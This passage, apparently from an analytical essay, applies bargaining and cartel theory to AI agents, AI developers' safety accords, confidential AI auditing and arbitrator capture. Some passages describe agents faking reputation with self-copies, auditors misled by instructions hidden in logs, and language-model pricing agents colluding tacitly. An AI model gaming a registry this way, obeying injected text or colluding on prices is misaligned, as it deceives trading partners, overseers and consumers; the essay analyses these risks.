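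The registry that keeps the records could charge $2,000 to join, or take a deposit. If *d* is 0.8, an honest newcomer who expects to stay would pay, since her trade is worth about $4,950 to her in total. The registry could also require newcomers to make no profit on their first four deals. Starting again would then cost a cheat about $2,340 in lost profits. But an agent could create copies of itself and have them complete their four deals with each other. A probation period measured in months would be harder to fake.

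Copies also make it unclear whose record should show the cheating. If the registry blacklists only the copy that cheated, its owner can keep using the other 999. If it blacklists every agent that runs on the same model, it punishes thousands of people who did nothing wrong. Attaching the record to the principal makes more sense, because the principal profits from the cheating and can change the agent's instructions.

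The diamond club's rules already address much of this problem. Bernstein reports that applicants must have spent two years in the industry, and that the club posts their photographs for ten days so members can object. New members pay $5,000 to join and spend two years on probation. An outsider who wants to use the trading hall needs a member to guarantee his debts. People who trade for a company don't get the protection of limited liability, so a dealer can't simply let one company fail and open another.

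An AI registry could copy most of these rules, but it couldn't rely on members to recognise each other by sight. It would need to know which person or company each agent acted for, and who owned the company, probably from passports and company registers. So even if the registry never asked a court to collect a debt, it would still depend on governments to keep a cheat from rejoining under another name.

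## Agreements between states and between AI developers

A government can identify someone who cheats on an agreement or seize their deposit, but nobody can reliably do the same to a government. Two states that want to avoid a war or an arms race therefore need a self-enforcing agreement. Rival AI developers are in much the same position if they work in different countries or their own government chooses not to get involved.

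### Why a better deal than war exists

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when fighting costs them both. In his example, two states have to divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each state on average (half of $100, minus $20), so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

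More generally, let *p* be state A's chance of winning, and let *a* and *b* be the costs of war to A and B as fractions of what they are fighting over. If neither state likes gambling, both prefer a peaceful split to war if it gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. If A is stronger, it can demand more, but a deal is still possible because war is costly for both.

Some prizes, such as a throne, are hard to divide. States can often get round this by adding money or other issues to the deal. A lottery is another option, and Fearon mentions Mafia bosses who apparently used one to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem, which makes sense because the loser of a lottery could still decide to fight. If only one of two states could control the first superintelligent AI, it could offer to share the income, but the other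 would have to trust it to keep paying.

Fearon concludes that rational states fail to reach a better deal for essentially two reasons. They may hide what they know about their strength and determination, or they may be unable to promise credibly to keep the deal.

### Hidden strength

If both states in the example are certain of winning, each expects $80 from a war, and no split of the $100 can give both that much. At least one must be wrong. They could compare what they know, but each gets a better deal by appearing stronger and more willing to fight than it is.

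Suppose A makes one final demand without knowing what a war would cost B, which is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $40. If A demands $50, B always accepts. If A demands $60, B fights whenever war would cost it less than $10, which is a quarter of the time. A then gets $52.50 on average (75% of $60 plus 25% of the $30 it would get on average from war). No other demand does better, so A accepts a 25% risk of war to gain an average of $2.50 more than it would get by demanding $50.

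Fearon proved that in a game like this, letting B talk first changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war, at least if A doesn't choose its demand at random. B would claim that war costs it very little whether or not this was true, so A would ignore the claim. An AI mediator that only passed on such claims wouldn't help either.

B could prevent the war by giving A evidence it could check, but B might not want to. If A learned that war would cost B $30, it could demand almost $80 and leave B with about $20. B would get $40 by keeping the figure secret.

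Disclosure can also weaken a state militarily. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, the Russians underestimated Japan's forces. The Japanese couldn't correct this by announcing how good their forces were, because the Russians had no reason to believe them. Explaining their plan to win might have ruined it. A neutral inspector who confirmed Japan's strength without revealing the plan might have helped.

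### When power is about to shift

Two states can fail to make peace even when neither hides anything. Suppose they divide an income of 1 in every period, and a payment next period is worth 0.9 times as much as one today. The whole stream of income is then worth 10 today. The winner of a war takes all the income permanently, and the war costs each side 0.5.

The declining state has a 45% chance of winning a war today, so war is worth 4.0 to it (45% of 10, minus 0.5), or 0.4 a period. From the next period on, its rival will be stronger and the declining state's chance will be only 35%. War would then be worth 3.0 to it, or 0.3 a period, so the rival could keep the peace by offering 0.3 a period and would have no reason to offer more.

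To prevent an attack today, the rival can give up at most all of today's income. The declining state would then get 1 now and 0.3 in every later period. Those later payments are worth 2.7 today, so the total is 3.7. This is less than 4.0, so the declining state attacks.

| | Declining state | Rising state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War now | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Everything today, then 0.3 a period | 3.7 | 6.3 | 10.0 |
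| Binding promise of 0.45 a period | 4.5 | 5.5 | 10.0 |

Both states would be better off with the binding promise than with war. The rising state would gladly make the promise today, but unless something bound it, it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. Making negotiation effortless would not change this, because both states already know every number in the table.

In Fearon's version, with *p*₁ and *p*₂ as the rising state's chances of winning now and later, *d* as the value of the next period relative to this one and *c* as the declining state's cost of war, the declining state attacks if

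*d*·*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*·(1 − *d*)²

Here the left side is 0.035 and the right side is 0.005. The declining state fights because it expects peace on bad terms, even if it doesn't fear a later attack.

The rising state could avoid the war by limiting its own growth. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 39%, it could expect 0.34 in each later period. Together with 0.94 of today's income, this would be worth 4.0 to the declining state, and the rising state would keep 6.0 instead of the 5.0 it would get from war. Fearon notes that European powers acquiring territory sometimes did something similar by letting their rivals make compensating gains. Such limits work without a binding promise because they reduce what the stronger state can demand later.

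Fearon uses the example of 1914, when German leaders worried about Russia's growing army, and Russia couldn't credibly promise to stay out of Austria-Hungary's affairs in the Balkans once it was stronger. He doubts that this caused the war by itself, but thinks it made Germany more willing to risk war.

A large advantage from striking first can also make peace impossible to keep. If whoever attacked first in the $100 example had an 80% chance of winning, each state could expect $60 from a surprise attack, and no split of the $100 can give them both $60. Repeated dealings don't help if the victim may not survive to retaliate. Fearon thinks such extreme cases are rare, and finds that even the leaders of July 1914 didn't reason this way.

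*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and sees a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state builds it. Fearon's term for an attack meant to stop a rival from gaining power is preventive, not pre-emptive. The risk depends on whether governments expect a lead in AI to be decisive and notice the shift in power while they can still act. If power shifted slowly, the stronger state's concessions would be more likely to keep up.

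### The political Coase theorem

The same problem arises inside a country. According to the political Coase theorem, people who face no transaction costs will agree on efficient policies no matter how they share political power. Acemoglu (2002) argued in *Why Not A Political Coase Theorem?* that the theorem fails because nobody can force those in power to keep their promises about how they will use that power.

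Suppose a ruler earns 10 a year from a port that only he may use. If merchants built ships and traded there, the port would earn 30. They offer him half, but he could take all 30 once they have paid for the ships, so they don't build them. He could instead give the merchants control of the government in return for a pension of 15, but then they could stop paying him.

To restrain rulers, Krier suggests automated audits, continuous monitoring of public spending, and software that looks for signs of corruption or of regulators serving the companies they regulate, in addition to public records of agreements.

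How well automated audits deter violations depends on what happens after they find one. Suppose a ruler would gain 15 by breaking his promise, and journalists would expose him half the time. If exposure would make him lose an election he values at 20, his expected loss is 10, so he breaks the promise. Automated audits that always exposed him would raise the expected loss to 20, and he would keep the promise. But if he faces no election and would lose only 2 from exposure, he breaks the promise even if exposure is certain.

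Public audits could still help in a dictatorship where many officials would resist the ruler only if others did too. A report that they all see at once might give them the confidence to act together. However, the ruler may be able to switch off the software or choose which records it receives.

*The Political Coase Theorem* (Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas, 2014) tested the effect of commitment in a laboratory. Groups did better when their members had more ways to bind themselves, even when using them required a shift in political power. People cooperated more than the model predicted when commitment was weak, and less when it was strong. Only large improvements in commitment had a significant effect, so if this result carries over to governments, slightly better auditing may achieve very little.

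### Confidential monitoring

Auditing is harder when the records contain secrets that a rival would love to have. Two developers that had promised to pause training could use confidential monitoring to share only the facts they had agreed on:

1. They agree on a question, such as whether either has trained a model above a certain size since 1 March.
2. An AI auditor on a sealed computer reads each developer's computing logs, staff messages and electricity bills, and asks for anything that seems to be missing.
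3. It answers the question and adds how confident it is that it saw everything and that nobody tried to mislead it.
4. Both developers receive the report, and the computer deletes the records.

The developers would have to trust the computer. Some chips can run a program in an isolated area that even the machine's owner can't look into, and produce signed proof of which program is running. Each developer could inspect the program beforehand, then use the proof to confirm that the same program is running. They would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has found a way into the isolated area.

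The parties would also have to trust the AI's judgement. Proof that the agreed model is running doesn't show that it is competent or that it would ignore an instruction hidden in a log file.

The records are probably the weakest point, as the oracle is for a smart contract. The computer can't prove that a developer handed over the files from every data centre. Suppliers' records help to check on a company, but a government could hide a data centre on a military base and order the suppliers to keep quiet.

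Even a good auditor would raise many false alarms if cheating were rare. Suppose one developer in twenty cheats, and the auditor catches 80% of cheats but also accuses 5% of honest developers. In a hundred audits, it would catch four cheats and accuse about five honest developers, so slightly more than half of its accusations would be wrong. The accused developers would deny cheating, and nobody else could check because the evidence was secret. The agreement would therefore have to let human inspectors see some of the evidence after an alarm.

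Detecting a breach also doesn't punish it. If there is no court to enforce the agreement and no deposit to forfeit, the honest developer can respond by resuming its own training. That is enough to deter cheating if the breach is discovered early. Suppose a developer gains a month's lead for every month it trains in secret, and needs a six-month lead to win the market. Monthly audits that reliably caught secret training would limit its lead to about a month, which might not be worth the trouble. If a two-week lead were enough to win, the same audits could come too late.

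Monitoring may not help when power is about to shift. In the example of the rising and declining states, neither state cheats in secret. An auditor could accurately report that the stronger state was now offering only 0.3, and the weaker one would still have to accept it.

### Promises between AI developers in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside each AI company, coordinating the pace of AI development across the industry, and cooperating globally. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed unilaterally to admitting the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same.

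A developer can let in evaluators without waiting for its rivals because this would set it back much less than slowing down would. Evaluators could also make the developer's claims about its models easier to believe, so this part of the proposal addresses the problem of private information. An agreement to coordinate the pace of AI development faces the commitment problem instead, and competition law may restrict it.

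On 29 September, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describe four layers of protection:

- controls that monitor models during training and use, including for attempts to hack other systems
- an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems
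- an outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that reviews the audits and makes sure the company acts on them

The accord is voluntary. Baker Botts notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism, that President Trump called it "morally binding", and that it doesn't seem to cover the rest of the industry.

The four layers don't restrict how fast a company trains or releases models, so they don't slow the race between developers. They also reassure rivals less than confidential monitoring would, because audit reports go to a company's own board and the layers don't require the company to show them to the other signatories. Even if OpenAI followed the accord perfectly, Google might not be able to tell, and vice versa.

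The companies have since agreed on some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, at a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They used their softest wording for the board committee that is supposed to make the company fix its problems, saying only that they "will aim to" have it meet by the same day.

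Deadlines are some progress because they make it easier to see who has broken a promise. But the White House statement, as CNA summarises it, doesn't mention a penalty for missing them.

Unlike states, these companies are subject to courts. They could sign a contract with deposits, and an American court could enforce it if it complied with competition law. Existing law might also give the accord some force. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and a company that publicly promised audits and then skipped them might face a similar complaint. The government's new Super Intelligence Force is considering how existing liability law could apply to AI companies, and is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

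Government enforcement also raises the suspicion that a slowdown would protect the leading developers from competition. According to Baker Botts, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. The leading developers might welcome a deal that slowed everyone equally, partly because it would preserve their lead. Smaller rivals would therefore have reason to refuse it or ask for something in return.

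### The United States and China

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, Axios reported. The next exchange was due by November.

An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose AI agents from a Chinese company accidentally break into an American hospital's network. The Chinese government could explain the accident before the US government treated it as an attack. But a government that had ordered the break-in would also call it an accident, so the explanation would be much more convincing if it came with logs that the other side could check.

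A limit on training would also run into the commitment problem. If one country expected to pull far ahead, it could promise to share the benefits, but the other would have no way to hold it to that promise later. Giving the weaker country chips or access to advanced models now would be more credible, because it would reduce the future gap in power. But the stronger country would find this much harder to accept if it worried about how its rival would use them.

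To monitor each other confidentially, the two governments would need an auditor they both trusted, and neither is likely to trust a model the other built. Each could supply its own model, and both models could run on the same sealed computer, with human inspectors stepping in if either flagged a breach. If each model wrongly flagged a compliant country in 5% of audits, and their errors were independent, almost 10% of audits of a compliant country would bring in the inspectors. The governments would have to agree beforehand on what those inspectors could see.

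## Who owns the mediator and the arbitrator

If AI makes mediation and arbitration cheap, many more people will depend on systems that somebody else owns and selects. The danger is capture, where a supposedly neutral institution comes to serve the interests of its owner or its most important customers. The United States and China could each refuse to let the other's model judge them, but a customer in dispute with her bank usually can't refuse the arbitrator, because the bank wrote the contract that names it.

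### What neutral means

People can check three separate things when someone claims that a mediator or arbitrator is neutral:

- **No stake in the outcome.** Whoever runs the system earns the same whichever side wins, including from future business.
- **Equal treatment.** If the parties swapped places and nothing else changed, the result would swap with them.
- **No hidden influence.** No owner, supplier or customer can affect the result without the parties knowing.

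A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a mediator earns a commission whenever a settlement includes a certain insurer's policy. It may treat landlord and tenant alike and still steer both towards an expensive policy. An arbitrator on a fixed salary has no stake in who wins, but she may always believe contractors over roofers. A trade association that openly runs arbitrations between its members and their customers hides nothing, but it has an obvious interest in the result.

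### The National Arbitration Forum

The National Arbitration Forum was the largest US arbitrator of credit-card and consumer-collection disputes until July 2009, when Minnesota's attorney general sued it. She accused it of consumer fraud, deceptive trade practices and false advertising, according to the Federalist Society's *National Arbitration Forum Settlement with Minnesota Attorney General* (2009). ABA Journal's *Minn. AG Sues Credit Card Arbitration Company, Claims Hidden Industry Ties* reports that she also claimed hedge funds tied to a large debt collector held a hidden stake in the company.

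The Forum denied the allegations but agreed within a week to stop taking consumer cases. It kept its work on internet domain names, according to Ballard Spahr's *NAF Agrees To Exit Consumer Arbitration Business* (2009). Because the lawsuit settled, the claims about ownership were never tested in court.

*Arbitration Abuse* (2009), a report by the House Oversight Committee's majority staff, gives more direct evidence from the case files. It compares 230 claims from one debt buyer that differed only in the debtor, the amount and the date of default. Two arbitrators dismissed all 58 of their claims, while three others granted all 172 of theirs in full. In 160 of the cases, the debt buyer had notified the debtor so late that the Forum's rules allowed the arbitrator to dismiss the claim. The first two arbitrators dismissed all 48 of the late claims they handled, and the other three granted all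 112 of theirs.

The Forum's staff assigned the cases, and a creditor could remove an arbitrator with a form letter. One arbitrator who dismissed faulty claims in Maine received no more cases there. The Forum justified this with a new written rule, which apparently excluded him because he wasn't a Maine attorney.

The Forum's dependence on repeat customers might explain the 230 decisions, since businesses filed more than 99% of the "consumer" cases for which the staff had data. Common ownership can't explain them, because all 230 came before the corporate restructuring that allegedly tied the Forum to debt collectors.

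The minority staff of the House Oversight Committee replied in *Justice or Avarice* (2009) that creditors also win 96% to 99% of debt cases in the courts of major cities. At the American Arbitration Association, consumers won some relief in 53.3% of the cases they filed. These figures are a good reason not to infer bias from a high win rate. An honest arbitrator will grant 95 of 100 claims if 95 are valid, and lenders mostly sue when their records look clear. Many borrowers never respond, and the parties may settle the doubtful cases.

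The 230 claims largely avoid this selection problem because they were so similar. They show that the choice of arbitrator could decide a case, but not that the Forum's staff assigned cases with that in mind. They also come from a single debt buyer, so they are weak evidence about consumer arbitration in general.

### When only one side knows the arbitrators

*Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) has better data on selection. It covers about 5,000 disputes between investors and their financial advisers under the rules of FINRA, which regulates US brokers. FINRA draws a random list of possible arbitrators, and each side strikes some names and ranks the rest.

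This procedure is fair if both sides know the arbitrators equally well. Suppose five arbitrators would award 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of a claim, and each side can strike two. If both know this, the firm strikes the two most generous, the customer strikes the two least generous, and the 50% arbitrator hears the case. If the customer knows nothing about the arbitrators, she strikes two of the remaining three at random, and her expected award falls to 40%.

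In the real cases, arbitrators with below-average awards were about 50% more likely to be chosen from the list than those with above-average awards. An arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the sum claimed, or $33,600 on the median claim of $240,000. In 2007, FINRA limited the number of names each side could strike, and the firms' advantage fell by more than half.

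Arbitrators also earn nothing unless someone selects them, so they have a reason to become friendlier to the side that knows their record. Egan and colleagues built a model of this competition and estimated that choosing arbitrators without the parties' input would raise the average award by $60,000. About 60% of that increase comes from firms' skill in striking names and 40% from the whole pool of arbitrators favoring firms. In the model, doubling arbitrators' pay would lower awards by $45,000, because arbitrators would compete harder for work.

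The $60,000 estimate depends on the model, but the evidence that firms choose better is quite strong because the lists were random. It is less clear where their knowledge comes from. Egan and colleagues found only modest evidence that a firm's own experience of arbitration helped it get friendlier arbitrators. Customers who hired specialist lawyers, however, got arbitrators who were 8 points more generous in their awards than the arbitrators customers got without a lawyer.

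A customer's AI delegate could read every published award, giving the customer as much information about the arbitrators as the firm has. If only a few customers used delegates this way, the pool of arbitrators would still lean towards the industry, but if most did, arbitrators would lose work by leaning either way.

### Choosing a forum for domain names

In disputes over internet domain names, the trademark owner who complains also chooses which approved organisation will hear the case. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Forum Selling and Domain-Name Disputes* (2016), the law professor Daniel Klerman argues that this gives those organisations a reason to favour trademark owners. His figures cover the first 18 months, from December 1999:

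| Provider | Share of cases | Trademark owner wins | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) | 60.4% | 80.0% | 56 days |
| National Arbitration Forum | 32.7% | 81.1% | 38 days |
| eResolution | 6.3% | 60.1% | 48 days |

eResolution closed in December 2001. Critics of an earlier study by the law professor Michael Geist suggested that the gap came from cases in which the domain's owner never replied. Geist (2002), in *Domain dispute bias goes from bad to worse*, therefore looked separately at contested cases. Trademark owners won 70% of these at WIPO and 69% at the Forum, but only 50% at eResolution. Geist also found that six people had decided 56.4% of the Forum's cases with a single panelist, and that trademark owners had won over 95% of those.

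Unlike FINRA's lists, these cases weren't random, so trademark owners with weaker claims may have gone to eResolution for other reasons. The same problem affects Geist's finding that owners won 68% of contested cases before one panelist and 46% before three, because either side can ask for three and tends to do so when the outcome is uncertain.

Kesan (2005), in *The Market for Private Dispute Resolution Services*, found that when trademark owners chose a provider, the length of a case mattered at least as much as bias. Klerman doubts that speed was the key factor, since WIPO was the slowest provider, became slower and still gained business. Averages from three providers can't show why thousands of trademark owners chose as they did, and both speed and bias probably played a part.

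*Repairing Trust in Domain Name Disputes Practices* (Adjibi, Avgetidis and colleagues, 2026), the largest study so far, examined 90,153 disputes up to August 2024 and found signs of forum shopping in about 30% of them. Most of these came from law firms that often switched between providers and seemed more likely to choose one where they had been winning. However, the study's estimate of each choice already used recent win rates as an input, which makes a correlation between the two easier to find. The study found little evidence that individual panelists had conflicts of interest. Forum shopping gives providers an incentive to favor the customers who choose them, but it doesn't prove that any provider did so.

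### How an AI system could be captured

An AI arbitrator doesn't need income from new cases, but its operator does. The operator's interests, or someone else's, could affect the arbitrator's decisions in several ways.

**Training data.** A model trained on past awards also learns their biases. One trained on the FINRA awards would probably reproduce the industry's advantage. Egan and colleagues estimate a shortfall of eight percentage points, which would cost a customer with a $240,000 claim about $19,000. This could happen without anyone intending it, even if the operator had no stake in the result.

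Most companies that sell AI services build on models from a few developers. Suppose a publisher brings a copyright claim against one of these developers, and the arbitrator runs on that developer's model. The publisher would have good reason to object even if the developer did nothing to influence the arbitrator. If the arbitrator ran on a rival's model instead, the developer might worry about bias against it. In a dispute over a pause in AI training, the most capable models might all come from the parties or their competitors.

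**Paid placement.** A mediator could find one settlement worth £1,000 to the parties combined and another worth £970 to them, under which a repair company pays the mediator's operator £50. If it proposes only the second, the parties lose £30 and never see the better settlement.

A builder and a client might agree to an AI arbitrator in 2027 and have their dispute in 2030, after the operator has replaced the model several times. Different companies' models have split the same surplus quite differently in negotiations, so a new version could favour buyers or sellers without anyone planning it. A large customer could also lobby the operator for a change that the other side never hears about.

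**Shared models.** If a firm has 100 cases before 100 arbitrators whose leanings vary as much as those at FINRA, the generous and strict arbitrators mostly cancel out, and the firm's average award would typically be off by only 1.4 percentage points. If one model that leans by 14 points decides all 100 cases, the average is off by 14 points. The risk grows if the same model also advised both sides, because copies of a model may rate the same arguments as convincing.

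### What the AI Arbitrator's users should be able to learn

The American Arbitration Association developed its AI Arbitrator with QuantumBlack, the AI business of the consulting firm McKinsey, Mondaq reports. Construction lawyers and arbitrators tested it, experts labelled examples for its training, and the association's AI Governance Committee supervises it. Hiring outside engineers is an ordinary way to build software, and it isn't evidence of bias. But McKinsey advises companies in many industries. A roofer in dispute with a large contractor might reasonably ask whether the contractor is a client. Users would have a fair basis for trust if they could find out:

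- which underlying model and version the system uses, and who supplies it
- whether McKinsey or the model's supplier earns more when the system handles more cases, and whether either can change it or read the files
- how often owners, contractors and subcontractors won in the 1,500 or so awards used for training
- whom the experts who labelled the examples usually represent
- when the association updates the system, and how its decisions on a fixed set of test cases change

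The association could publish all of this without revealing any party's confidential award. The law may eventually require some of it. The European Union's AI Act classes AI that helps decide disputes much as a court would as "high-risk", and requires its developers to meet standards for transparency and the quality of training data.

### One platform or many

Capture does more damage when people have no alternative. A mediator is more useful if the other side already uses it, and one that has handled a million disputes can predict better than a newcomer what people will accept. Shahidi and colleagues expect proprietary data to help some agent providers stand out. They also think the market for agents could become as concentrated as the market for the underlying models if successful providers turn out to need their own models.

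Standard clauses strengthen this tendency, since a company that uses the same clause in a million contracts chooses the arbitrator for all those customers. Egan and colleagues cite a government study that found that over 80% of the clauses it examined for credit cards, current accounts, prepaid cards and mobile phones included the American Arbitration Association as a possible forum.

On the other hand, switching between AI agents should be easy because they take instructions in ordinary language. A user could give a new delegate the same description of what she wants and have it working within minutes. Krier relies on this kind of competition to keep agents loyal. It should work reasonably well for delegates if users can tell how well theirs perform, but the employees in Anthropic's market apparently couldn't.

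Switching works less well for arbitrators than for delegates. A user can replace her delegate on her own, but both parties have to agree to a new arbitrator, and once a dispute begins, the side that expects to win will refuse. Even where switching is easy, the market can be concentrated. In domain-name disputes, trademark owners can choose any of five providers for each case, yet two of the five received 93% of the 116,341 disputes counted by Adjibi and colleagues. Because only the trademark owner chooses, competition may reward providers for pleasing trademark owners.

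### What the remedies catch

| Remedy | What it can detect or prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Swap tests | Decisions that depend on a party's name or place in the file | Rules that favour whoever keeps better records |
| Published models | Bias that outsiders can find by running their own cases | Hidden triggers, and parties who rehearse on a copy |
| Outside audits | Concealed owners, payments and patterns in case assignment | Missing records, and auditors who want to be rehired |
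| Joint selection | Providers that both sides know to be biased | Bias that only one side knows about |
| Several arbitrators | One model's unusual mistakes | Mistakes that the models share |
| User or public ownership | Pressure from private shareholders | Control by the largest users, or by a government that is a party |
| Proof of running code | Secret replacement of the agreed model | Bias in the model that the parties agreed to |

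Swap tests are easy to run with AI because a model can decide the same case twice without remembering the first attempt. Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 old cases, then reruns them with the submissions in reverse order, and the winner changes in 60. The model picks whichever side comes first in 45 of those and whichever comes second in 15. Chance would very rarely produce such an uneven split, so coming first raises a party's chance of winning by about 3 percentage points. The auditor can repeat the test with the parties' names exchanged. But if the model always accepts a lender's computer records over a borrower's memory, exchanging names won't reveal it, because whichever party is named as the lender still has the records.

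A swap test of the Forum's individual arbitrators would not have exposed a skewed assignment of cases, but an audit could if the records were complete. Researchers noticed the pattern because California required arbitration companies to publish their results, but the House majority's staff found that the Forum had left out thousands of cases.

Klerman proposes letting both sides in domain name disputes strike an equal number of providers, which would reward neutrality. FINRA already uses a similar rule for arbitrators, and Egan and colleagues show how it fails when only the firm knows whom to strike. Publishing the models used as arbitrators would reduce the firm's information advantage, since a customer's delegate could test each one as thoroughly as the firm does. Random assignment from an approved list would avoid the problem altogether, but it would give more power to whoever approves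 the list.

A panel of models from different companies could outvote a biased one, as long as the others don't share its bias. But the three models that Kota tested on prediction markets often made the same mistakes. Another remedy, letting arbitrators compete for customers, can make the bias worse, as it does in the FINRA model. Paying arbitrators a fixed amount whether or not anyone selects them would weaken their incentive to please the informed side.

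Ownership by users works best when the users regularly switch sides. A diamond dealer is a buyer one day and a seller the next, so he has little reason to want a club that favours either. Lenders and borrowers rarely switch sides, and lenders would have more time and money to spend on running a jointly owned arbitrator. If users got votes in proportion to their business or the tokens they held, a few large users could control the arbitrator, as they can in some blockchain votes. Public ownership doesn't remove the desire for more cases either. WIPO is an intergovernmental body, yet trademark owners won about as often there as at the privately owned Forum.

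Proof of which code is running is most useful when combined with a swap test, because the parties can test a model before they sign and check years later that the same model decided their case. The proof must also cover the operator's instructions to the model, since one added sentence such as "treat the bank's records as reliable" could change the result. A frozen model keeps its faults, including weakness to any tricks people have since discovered for fooling it. The contract could therefore allow an update if both sides accept it after seeing the new version's results on the same test cases, and name a human arbitrator in case they can't agree.

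## Cartels, coups and extortion

Even a mediator that doesn't favor its owner serves only the people who use it. If ten firms ask it to help them raise prices, treating the firms fairly does not protect their customers. The last of the six premises, that easier coordination will benefit helpful coalitions more than harmful ones, has the least supporting evidence.

### When a cartel holds together

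A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to keep prices high. Suppose ten firms sell the same product at the same cost. If they all charge what a monopolist would charge, they earn 10 each per period, or 100 in total. A firm that secretly undercuts the others by a penny wins every customer and earns almost 100 per period until the others notice. The others then cut their prices to cost, and no firm makes a profit from then on.

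With *d* again as the value today of a dollar earned one period later, staying in the cartel is worth 10/(1 − *d*) to each firm, and cheating is worth 100. For *n* equal firms, the cartel holds if

*d* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

Ten firms therefore need a *d* of at least 0.9. A period is the time the other firms take to notice a price cut and respond, so faster detection raises *d*. The table uses an assumed interest rate of 5% a year.

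| Time before the others notice | *d* | Largest cartel that holds |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 0.86 | 7 firms |
| One year | 0.95 | 21 firms |
| One month | 0.996 | 246 firms |
| One day | 0.9999 | About 7,500 firms |

The ten firms can sustain their cartel if software catches a cheat within a day, but not if the cheat stays hidden for three years. No real cartel would have 7,500 members, because so many firms would struggle to agree on a price and new sellers would enter to share the profits. Once detection takes only days, those problems limit the cartel more than cheating does.

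The same arithmetic applies to useful agreements. A firm in the ten-member cartel gains 90 by cheating and loses 10 in every later period. If breaking a safety pact would gain a developer nine times what the pact was worth to it per period, the developer would also need a *d* of 0.9 to keep to it. Faster detection would help just as much as it does in the cartel.

Price cuts are often easier to detect than broken safety promises. Hotels and shops post their prices online, where a rival's program can check them every minute, while an AI developer can train a model in secret. Many cartels will therefore probably have fast ways to detect cheating before safety pacts do.

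### Pricing programs that collude without talking

Pricing programs may learn to charge high prices even if nobody tells them to. Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed this in 2020 with Q-learning, in which a program tries different prices and learns which are profitable. When one program cut its price, the other charged low prices for several periods before gradually raising them again. But these programs needed long and costly training, and competitors could easily exploit them.

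Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices against each other for 300 periods. Each agent saw both sides' past prices and its own sales and profits. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion that it should collude or avoid price wars. The agents couldn't exchange messages.

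If each unit costs $1 to make, the experiment's demand formula implies a price of about $1.47 under ordinary competition and about $1.92 under a monopoly. The agents consistently charged more than the competitive price, by an amount that depended on a few lines in their instructions. One version repeated that profit came first, while the other mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume. The first version led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level.

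Fish and colleagues also returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars. The agent then set a higher price than before, so concern about price wars was at least part of the cause of the high prices. The main results also held for GPT-5.2. A company could apparently get cartel-like prices from instructions that its lawyers would consider harmless.

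A study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that pricing algorithms raised margins only when all the local competitors adopted them, according to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026). We would expect this if the algorithms had learned not to undercut each other.

Keppo and colleagues tested how easily such collusion breaks down, mainly with agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1:

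| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Patient agents could see each other's price cuts almost at once, so the cartel condition would hold for far more than five of them. They probably failed to collude because they had to settle on a high price without talking. AI delegates that could negotiate wouldn't have this difficulty, so tools for finding deals might help large cartels even more than detecting price cuts quickly would.

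Agents can also divide a market instead of raising prices together. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which language-model firms that sold several goods came to specialise in different ones, even without communicating directly.

### RealPage and the casino hotels

US law forbids competitors from agreeing on prices, but it generally allows high prices that arise without an agreement. In recent cases, courts have therefore considered whether firms that use the same pricing software have agreed on prices through it.

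RealPage sells software that recommends rents. According to the US government, competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data about their buildings, and the software used it to recommend rents to all of them. Renters began suing in late 2022, and the government sued in 2024.

In May 2026, a judge approved a settlement of the government's case against RealPage (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech that month by Daniel Glad, who leads US criminal antitrust enforcement, sets out the main terms. RealPage may use only rental data that is at least twelve months old, may not report rents for any area smaller than a state, and must accept a court-appointed monitor. Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press that RealPage paid the government no damages and admitted no wrongdoing.

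In October 2026, a court approved settlements that gave renters nearly $360 million from their own lawsuits (Strupp 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Because the lawsuits settled, no trial established whether RealPage's customers had formed a cartel or how much they had raised rents.

Under the cartel condition, a twelve-month delay alone wouldn't stop a cartel of up to 21 firms. The ban on local figures probably matters more, because a landlord can't identify a cheat from a statewide average. But landlords can still look up each other's advertised rents.

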